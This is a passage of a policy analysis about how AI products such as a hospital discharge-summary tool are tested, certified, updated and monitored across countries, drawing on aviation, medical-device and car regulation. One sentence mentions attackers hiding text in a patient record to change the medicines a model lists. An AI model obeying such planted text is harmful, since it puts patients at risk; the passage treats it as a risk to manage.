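A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model passed some attempts and failed others on 39 tasks, and the other did so on 45. The fraud and leakage results came from a single run of 156 tasks in each language, so a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks.

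Other settings mattered less than the teams expected. Rewording the agents' general instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the agents could process added almost no successes. More randomness lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Faults in the test environment were a bigger concern. Signs of such faults, including missing files, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py".

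Repeating each case reduces the noise from random output, but it can't replace new cases. Suppose 10 in every 100 patient records make the discharge tool fail half the time, and the other 90 never do. The true failure rate is 5 per cent. If a laboratory draws n records at random and runs each one k times, the standard error of its result is

√(0.0225/n + 0.025/(nk)).

The first term comes from the choice of records and the second from the tool's randomness. With 100 records and one run each, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Running each record ten times lowers it only to 1.6, while running 1,000 different records once each produces the same number of drafts and lowers it to 0.7. Two laboratories that each report "1,000 drafts" may therefore have very different amounts of evidence.

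### Three laboratories and one discharge tool

Suppose three laboratories test how often the same version of the discharge tool leaves medicines out of its drafts. Laboratory A reports omissions in 2 per cent of drafts, B in 5 per cent and C in 9 per cent. The regulator first needs to know how many drafts each laboratory tested.

If each tested 100 drafts from its own random selection of records, they found 2, 5 and 9 failures. The pooled rate p̄ is 16 in 300, or 5.3 per cent, so with no real difference each laboratory would expect about 5.3 failures. A standard test adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts xᵢ and the expected count, and scales them by the variation that chance would produce:

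X² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − np̄)² / (np̄(1 − p̄)) ≈ 4.9.

With three laboratories, the probability of a value at least this large by chance is about e^(−X²/2), here 9 per cent, so the regulator can't rule out sampling noise. Comparing only A and C would be misleading, even though the 95 per cent interval for their difference just excludes zero, because choosing the two most extreme results after seeing them makes a chance difference look real.

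If each laboratory tested 1,000 drafts, X² is ten times as large and the probability falls to about 1 in 40 billion. Even after dividing X² by 2.45, the earlier multiplier for wards whose summaries tend to fail together, the probability is only about 1 in 21,000. The laboratories' methods or records must differ in some way.

Regrading the saved drafts is the easiest way to start looking for it. One panel of pharmacists grades all 3,000 under a single rule, without knowing which laboratory each came from.

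| Laboratory | Failures by its own grading | Failures by the panel's grading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 1,000 | 46 of 1,000 |
| B | 50 of 1,000 | 51 of 1,000 |
| C | 90 of 1,000 | 56 of 1,000 |

Chance alone would produce a spread at least as large as the remaining one about 60 per cent of the time, so differences in grading explain nearly all of the original gap. Laboratory A had accepted "continue as before" as a stated dose, while Laboratory C had counted it as a missing medicine every time.

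If the gap had remained after regrading, the laboratories would have run the same records through all three set-ups. Matching results would have meant that the original records differed in difficulty. If the results still differed, the likely cause would have been the set-ups, such as an output length limit that cuts off the last medicines in a long summary.

If the limit is 3 per cent, the tool passes under A's grading and fails under the panel's. Somebody therefore has to decide what "missing" means before the next test, and the regulator should not average 2, 5 and 9 instead.

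### The network's best-practice document

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its first guidance for outside testers. Under this guidance, testers should always score with the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts if they want to find out the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. If the three institutes had agreed in 2024 whether they were measuring the best a model could do, their reading scores would have been easier to interpret.

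Much of the guidance addresses faults that the exercises exposed. Testers should check automated graders against people on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and read the transcripts of failed runs. They should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. They should record the model version, the settings, the exact test code and the company that serves the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different companies. Output can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests.

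The document covers automated tests of models but not agents, hostile testing or the interpretation of results. A laboratory could follow all of it and still have no agreed way to test the complete discharge tool. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had already listed the testing of whole systems among the network's open questions, along with how flexible a standard report template should be. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

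### Who can repeat the test

A country that can't run a test itself has to take other countries' results on trust. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examine who is in that position. Their framework covers who holds power over an evaluation, on what terms others get access to the resources, whether the evaluation is adequate for its purpose, and how independent the evaluators are. They divide power into *design authority* (control over what to test and how to score it) and *infrastructure authority* (control over the computers, data, money and model access).

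Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 projects that evaluated AI in Africa. Where African teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure, they never had more than partial independence, usually because they relied on free computing credits that a company could end. Two projects reached high independence, including a collection of tweets in five southern African languages that relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

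They then coded every member's part in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's role grew from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Four institutes made substantial design contributions without leading an exercise, and Kenya's was the only one of them for which the reports record no model runs.

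Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work. Both countries may have agreed to specialise, but Adan and colleagues say this can't be determined from the documents. Dividing the work also has advantages, because running everything on one platform removes many accidental differences. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) found that agreeing on the prompts for the hacking tests in advance saved time later.

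But a fault in the common platform affects everyone's results. In the exercise on agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's annotators could see bad verdicts in Kiswahili, but they had no documented way to change the grader and rerun the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. A less demanding minimum for a shared platform would be to let every participating country rerun a sample of the tests.

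### Three recognition schemes

A foreign regulator has no duty to accept a result, even when two laboratories agree on it. Aviation, IT security and medicine each have an arrangement to address this, but what members agree to accept differs among the three.

| Arrangement | What members accept from each other | What they keep for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| US–EU aviation safety agreement | Most of the other authority's findings on a design | Their own approval, and the right to examine selected parts |
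| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement | Certificates based on jointly developed profiles, and otherwise only those at the two lowest levels | Their own rules on what governments may buy |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | One audit of the maker's quality system | Approval of each device, and inspections when they suspect a problem |

The aviation agreement took effect in 2011. The authority where the manufacturer is based does most of the work of certifying a new aircraft, and the other authority concentrates on features that are new or especially important to safety. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Europe relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of American designs. In March 2019 EASA grounded the MAX a day before the FAA. It then reviewed the flight controls itself, made its own test flights and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Patrick Ky, then EASA's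 director, said the agency would examine American designs more independently in future. The agreement survived because it let Europe examine a design more closely without ending recognition.

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement originally recognised each other's certificates up to the fourth of the seven assurance levels. Makers could write their own security targets, and they chose and paid the laboratory. Anderson observed that this encouraged them to look for the most lenient evaluator. Members also came to doubt that a level-four evaluation meant the same thing in different countries. In 2014 they agreed to recognise certificates above level two only if the product followed a collaborative protection profile, which also specifies the tests. A group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves for smartcards and similar devices, for which their laboratories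 had developed common methods of attack. In both cases, members recognised higher levels where they had agreed on the tests in detail.

The medical programme requires less agreement. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one audit of a maker's quality system in place of separate routine ones. A private auditing organisation checks the system against the international quality standard and each country's additional rules. The five regulators jointly assess the auditors and watch some of them at work. An auditor who finds a serious enough problem must tell the regulators within five working days, so a maker can't avoid the finding by switching auditors. Canada has required these audits for most devices since 2019. None of the five has to accept another's decision that a device is safe, which probably made the programme easier to join.

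### When makers choose the laxest assessor

Recognition gives makers a reason to look for a lenient assessor, because one certificate lets them sell in every participating country. Suppose five countries each have one assessor for discharge tools. Four of them wrongly pass 5 per cent of unsafe tools and the fifth passes 40 per cent. Without recognition, the fifth assessor's mistakes affect only its own country. With full recognition, the maker of an unsafe tool can apply there and have a 40 per cent chance of selling in all five. If the maker may try every assessor in turn without telling the others, and the assessors' mistakes are independent, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 51 per cent.

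European type approval once gave countries little power to act on doubts about another country's approval. In 2016 German officials reported that some Fiat diesels cut back their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. Italy had approved the cars and defended them. Germany could complain but could not withdraw the Italian approval. Rules that took effect in 2020 gave other member states and the European Commission more power to test approved vehicles and order corrections.

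A shared platform could make this kind of shopping harder by opening its register of test attempts to every participating regulator. It could also send every laboratory the same stored summaries to grade and then publish the scores, which would expose a lenient laboratory before it had passed many products. Countries that accept a certificate also need the right to suspend it at home, since their patients bear the risk. Governments can undermine recognition by using that right to protect local companies, so a country that suspends a certificate should have to publish its evidence.

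Regulators could recognise a foreign laboratory's measurement of the discharge tool without accepting the foreign pass mark. One country might allow missing medicines in 2 per cent of drafts and another in 1 per cent, and both could use the same error count. The count would apply only to the language and type of record tested. A regulator in Kenya might accept a Singaporean laboratory's results on hostile prompts in English, but it would still need a local test if Kenyan doctors' notes mix English and Kiswahili. Pharmacists who read both languages would need to check the automated grader used in that test.

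## Handling updates, accidents and withdrawal of approval

A test result covers only one version of the discharge tool, even if several countries accept it. Developers may replace a base model several times a year, but certification was developed for designs that stayed the same for years. Requiring a complete new certificate for every update would lead makers to put off updates, including those that fix dangerous faults. But if no update needed approval, hospitals would soon be using a version that no laboratory had tested.

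### Which changes reopen an aircraft's approval

Under US aviation rules, set out in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change to an approved design is *minor* if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. All other changes are *major*. The manufacturer must normally show that a major change, and every area it affects, meets the rules in force on the date of application. The manufacturer may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant, that an area is unaffected, or that the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

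The FAA (2000) adopted this approach because manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly modifying old ones. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (FAA, 2013) explains that small changes had added up to products significantly different from the originals. After the crashes of the 737 MAX, itself a modified design, Congress told the FAA to review the rule with foreign authorities. *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (FAA, 2022) reports that the authorities considered setting a date after which nobody could amend a type certificate, but decided against it. They preferred to judge whether a design needs a new certificate by comparing it with the aircraft as first certified, which makes a long series of small changes harder to miss. The FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025 (Broderick, *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*), but its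 advisory committee was still sending recommendations in July 2026.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposes that engineers classify every part of a changed aircraft as directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. If a manufacturer fits a new wing, the wing is directly affected. The section of fuselage that holds it is indirectly affected because it carries different loads. The fuselage further forward and aft is undetermined until somebody measures the loads there. If those loads match the old ones, that part is unaffected. If the engineers don't investigate, or get an unclear answer, the part counts as affected. The manufacturer may still use old test data to show that an affected part complies, but the part remains classified as affected.

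No part of a new base model can be treated as unaffected, as the distant fuselage can, because any of the model's answers might change. Under the committee's default, everything the model writes would count as affected. The record connector and the program that checks drafts against the medicines chart could count as unaffected, provided the new model works with them in exactly the same way as the old one.

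### Changes approved in advance

A US law of December 2022 lets medical device makers get some changes approved before they make them. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out the changes in it without applying again. The current guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts, which might look like this for the discharge tool:

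| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance expected from it | Further training on the abbreviations of hospitals already using the tool |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests with pass marks, and how the update reaches users | New records from each hospital, with no more omissions than the original version |
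| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks | Better reading of local notes, but a risk of confusing two hospitals' abbreviations |

In the December 2024 edition, the FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new model detects instability almost as well as the original device, within a margin fixed beforehand. A retrained model that passes can go into use with updated labelling. If it can also predict instability before it begins, the maker would need a new application to add that use, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A maker must also apply again if it tests a permitted change against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

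Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices that reached the US market from 2023 to 2025. They could not say why more makers did not use them.

The plans best suit makers that train their own models. The discharge tool's maker can't describe a base model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The maker could propose to accept any successor that passes a fixed set of tests, but the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation on generative AI for mental health, includes how specific such plans can be in its list of questions to consider.

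Carmakers can send new software to cars that customers already own. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers these updates in countries that apply it. According to Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, the regulation is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with its type approval and continues to do so. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates and must check whether each update affects a type-approved function. If one does, the approval authority may have to extend the approval before the update goes out. An identification number that can be read from the car links its software to the approval, according to the testing company UL Solutions. If an update fails, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

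This spares the authority from reviewing every update, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise which ones matter. The identification numbers also cover only functions that a UN regulation governs, such as braking. No such regulation covers the in-car assistant's explanations, so a new base model could probably reach every car without an authority testing its advice.

### When a base model changes beneath several products

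On a shared platform, one supplier's update can affect certified products in three sectors on the same day. Suppose the developer of model M7 announces that M8 will replace it. A platform could use the following procedure, with illustrative time limits counted from the announcement:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the change, supply M8 for testing and keep M7 running | Model developer | Day 0 |
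| Run the common tests on both models and send every maker the results | Platform laboratory | Day 14 |
| List the safety claims the change could affect, counting doubtful ones as affected | Each product maker | Day 30 |
| Retest those claims in the complete product | Laboratory or maker, depending on the product | Day 90 |
| Extend, narrow or refuse the certificate | The body that issued it | Day 120 |
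| Release M8 in stages, and return to M7 if errors rise | Each product maker | Day 180, when M7 may end |

The same steps should follow a change to the developer's filters or default settings, since such a change can alter the model's answers even when the model file stays the same.

The clean cases that the discharge tool completed with M7 can reduce the work of testing M8, but they can't replace those tests. The laboratory could run M8 on the same 2,995 records and have an ordinary program compare the new medicine lists with the old ones. If 8 per cent differ, pharmacists need to read about 240 drafts, which takes 40 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 500 hours for the full set. This works only if the pharmacists graded the old drafts correctly and the maker never saw the records. The laboratory should add some new records in case the maker did see them.

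A better model can also make the whole product worse. With M7, the tool makes a harmful omission in 1 of 1,000 drafts and doctors catch nine in ten, so 1 in 10,000 patients goes home with an uncorrected omission. Suppose M8 makes half as many omissions, but they are subtler and doctors catch only seven in ten. The rate rises to 0.3 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. The laboratory therefore also has to repeat the test with doctors.

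| | Discharge tool | Maintenance assistant | In-car assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to retest | Medicine lists, and how many errors doctors catch | Torque values, aircraft variants and outdated manuals | Every answer about a red warning light, including reworded questions |
| Who tests | Laboratory assigned by the medical regulator | Laboratory paid by the insurers' pool | Carmaker, with results open to the regulator |
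| Time allowed for retesting | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| If M7 disappears first | Doctors write the summaries themselves | The assistant shows the manual page without writing an answer | The car reads out the handbook's text |

Some updates can't wait for full testing. If attackers have found a way to change medicines through text hidden in a patient record, staying on M7 may be riskier than moving to an untested M8. The certifier could allow M8 for 30 days while the laboratory tests it, on condition that a pharmacist checks every summary.

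A developer might also retire M7 early because it is expensive to run, or go out of business. The platform could refuse to list a base model unless its developer agrees to keep each version available for the full 180 days and to leave a copy with an independent host. A small product maker probably couldn't negotiate those terms alone. If M7 becomes unavailable anyway, the certificate no longer covers the product, and the fallback in the table applies. Hospitals need to practise using the fallback, because doctors who have used the tool for two years may have no time set aside for writing summaries.

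### How each sector learns of failures

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, which operators must obey. ARSA (2026), an association of repair firms, lists one for certain Embraer aircraft. It requires operators to inspect the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal tail for excess play and to replace parts if necessary. The FAA published it on 1 June 2026, and it took effect five weeks later. If the fix requires a new design, the manufacturer must submit one at the FAA's request and give the details to all operators.

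A directive's effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the fault. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered operators to give pilots instructions for dealing with a false sensor reading, but this did not prevent the second crash.

Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that did no harm. Pilots, mechanics and others can send them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use these reports to calculate how often a mistake happens. A mechanic who never realises that the maintenance assistant gave the wrong torque won't report it, and an accident investigator might blame the mechanic for the loose bolt.

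In the United States, medical device makers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must report too, but individual doctors do not have to. The reports often contain little information about software. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports on AI devices. About a quarter described problems that might have involved the AI, and another third contained too little information to tell. A missing blood thinner could easily go unreported, because the patient may have a stroke weeks later in another hospital.

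Manufacturers start most medical device recalls themselves. A recall can mean removing a device from use, but for software it is often an update or a warning to users. A manufacturer may therefore call the same correction a recall or routine maintenance, depending on how serious it thinks the fault is.

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and since June 2025 they have had five days to report the most serious. The reports have given researchers much better data than before, but they don't include the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. They also leave out near misses. The order would not cover a fire that followed bad advice from the in-car assistant.

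### Recalls of AI medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Of these events, 79 (43.4 per cent) occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices that took the 510(k) route. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events.

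The 43 per cent figure is easy to misread, because a single device could have several recalls. Only about 3.4 per cent of the devices had their first recall within a year. Not all the recalls concerned AI, since at least 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards that could arise in any machine.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the team allowed for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. This could reflect pressure to launch quickly, as the team suggests, but listed companies may also have more devices in use and better systems for finding faults.

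Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so some makers may have done unreported validation studies. The study also missed software fixes that makers did not label as recalls. Healthcare Brew (2025) quotes a US health department spokesperson who said it "is not able to confirm" the numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar link between missing clinical evidence and recalls among 903 devices, although the two samples probably overlap heavily. Neither study can show that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls.

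Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The discharge tool's certificate could likewise expire after a year unless the maker shows, from checks of live drafts, that omissions are still within the limit. The regulator would then not have to prove that the tool was unsafe to end its approval.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

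Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff planned to show regulators the full video, but connection problems probably interrupted it in some meetings, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen the video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

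In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. It estimated that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had based its safety comparison on one million driverless miles, which had at most about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the fault.

Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Losing its permits and regulators' trust probably cost the company far more than the fines.

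Cruise filed its reports on time, as the reporting order required, but a regulator that receives only a company's summary can't see what the company has left out. For serious incidents, a shared platform should require the unedited record within a day. For the discharge tool, that means the patient record as the model received it, the model's draft and the version the doctor signed, all under the same privacy rules as other medical records.

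### Passing a fault from one sector to another

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots. The crash helped persuade the FAA to set up a confidential reporting system.

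Makers of products that share a base model are in much the same position as those airlines. Suppose mechanics notice that the maintenance assistant sometimes gives the torque for the wrong bolt. Its maker finds that this happens when a table continues onto a second page, because the model matches the values to the wrong rows. Because they use the same model, the discharge tool might attach a dose to the wrong medicine on a two-page chart, and the in-car assistant might misread a table of warning lights. But the makers of those two products would have no reason to read reports about aircraft maintenance.

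A platform could warn makers about this fault if it kept a register of which products use which base model. The laboratory would first try to reproduce the error outside the maintenance assistant, using an invented table. If it succeeded, it would alert every maker on the register and give them the model version, the circumstances and the table. Each maker would have 14 days to report whether its own product was affected. A hazard that could kill someone would justify an immediate warning, marked as unconfirmed.

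Reproducing an error before sending out an alert keeps the number of alerts manageable. If 40 products use M7 and their makers file a total of 50 reports a month, forwarding every report to every maker would produce about 2,000 notices. If the laboratory can trace only five of the faults to the base model and forwards only those, the total falls to about 200.

Companies will object that such alerts reveal confidential information. The maintenance assistant's maker may not want competitors to know about its problems, and hospitals can't circulate patient records. But an alert doesn't need to include the product's name or any real document, because the invented table is enough to test for the fault. The source may still be obvious when only two or three products use a model. Attackers could also learn from an alert how to exploit a fault. Software security teams face the same problem, and often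 tell the affected companies privately first, then publish the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days.

The objections about liability are harder to answer. A maker that reports a fault creates evidence that an injured patient's lawyer could use against it, and once it receives an alert, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Some companies might therefore prefer to stay out of the scheme, so a platform would have to make participation a condition of certification.

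American law already protects some safety reports. Under FDA rules, a report about a device is not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm, and courts may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages. Lawmakers could protect reports to a shared platform similarly, while still letting patients use the underlying medical records and software logs in court. The protection should not cover a company that knowingly leaves out an important fact or does nothing after receiving an alert. If the discharge tool's maker ignored the warning about two-page tables and a patient then received the wrong dose, the patient's lawyers should be able to use the alert as evidence.
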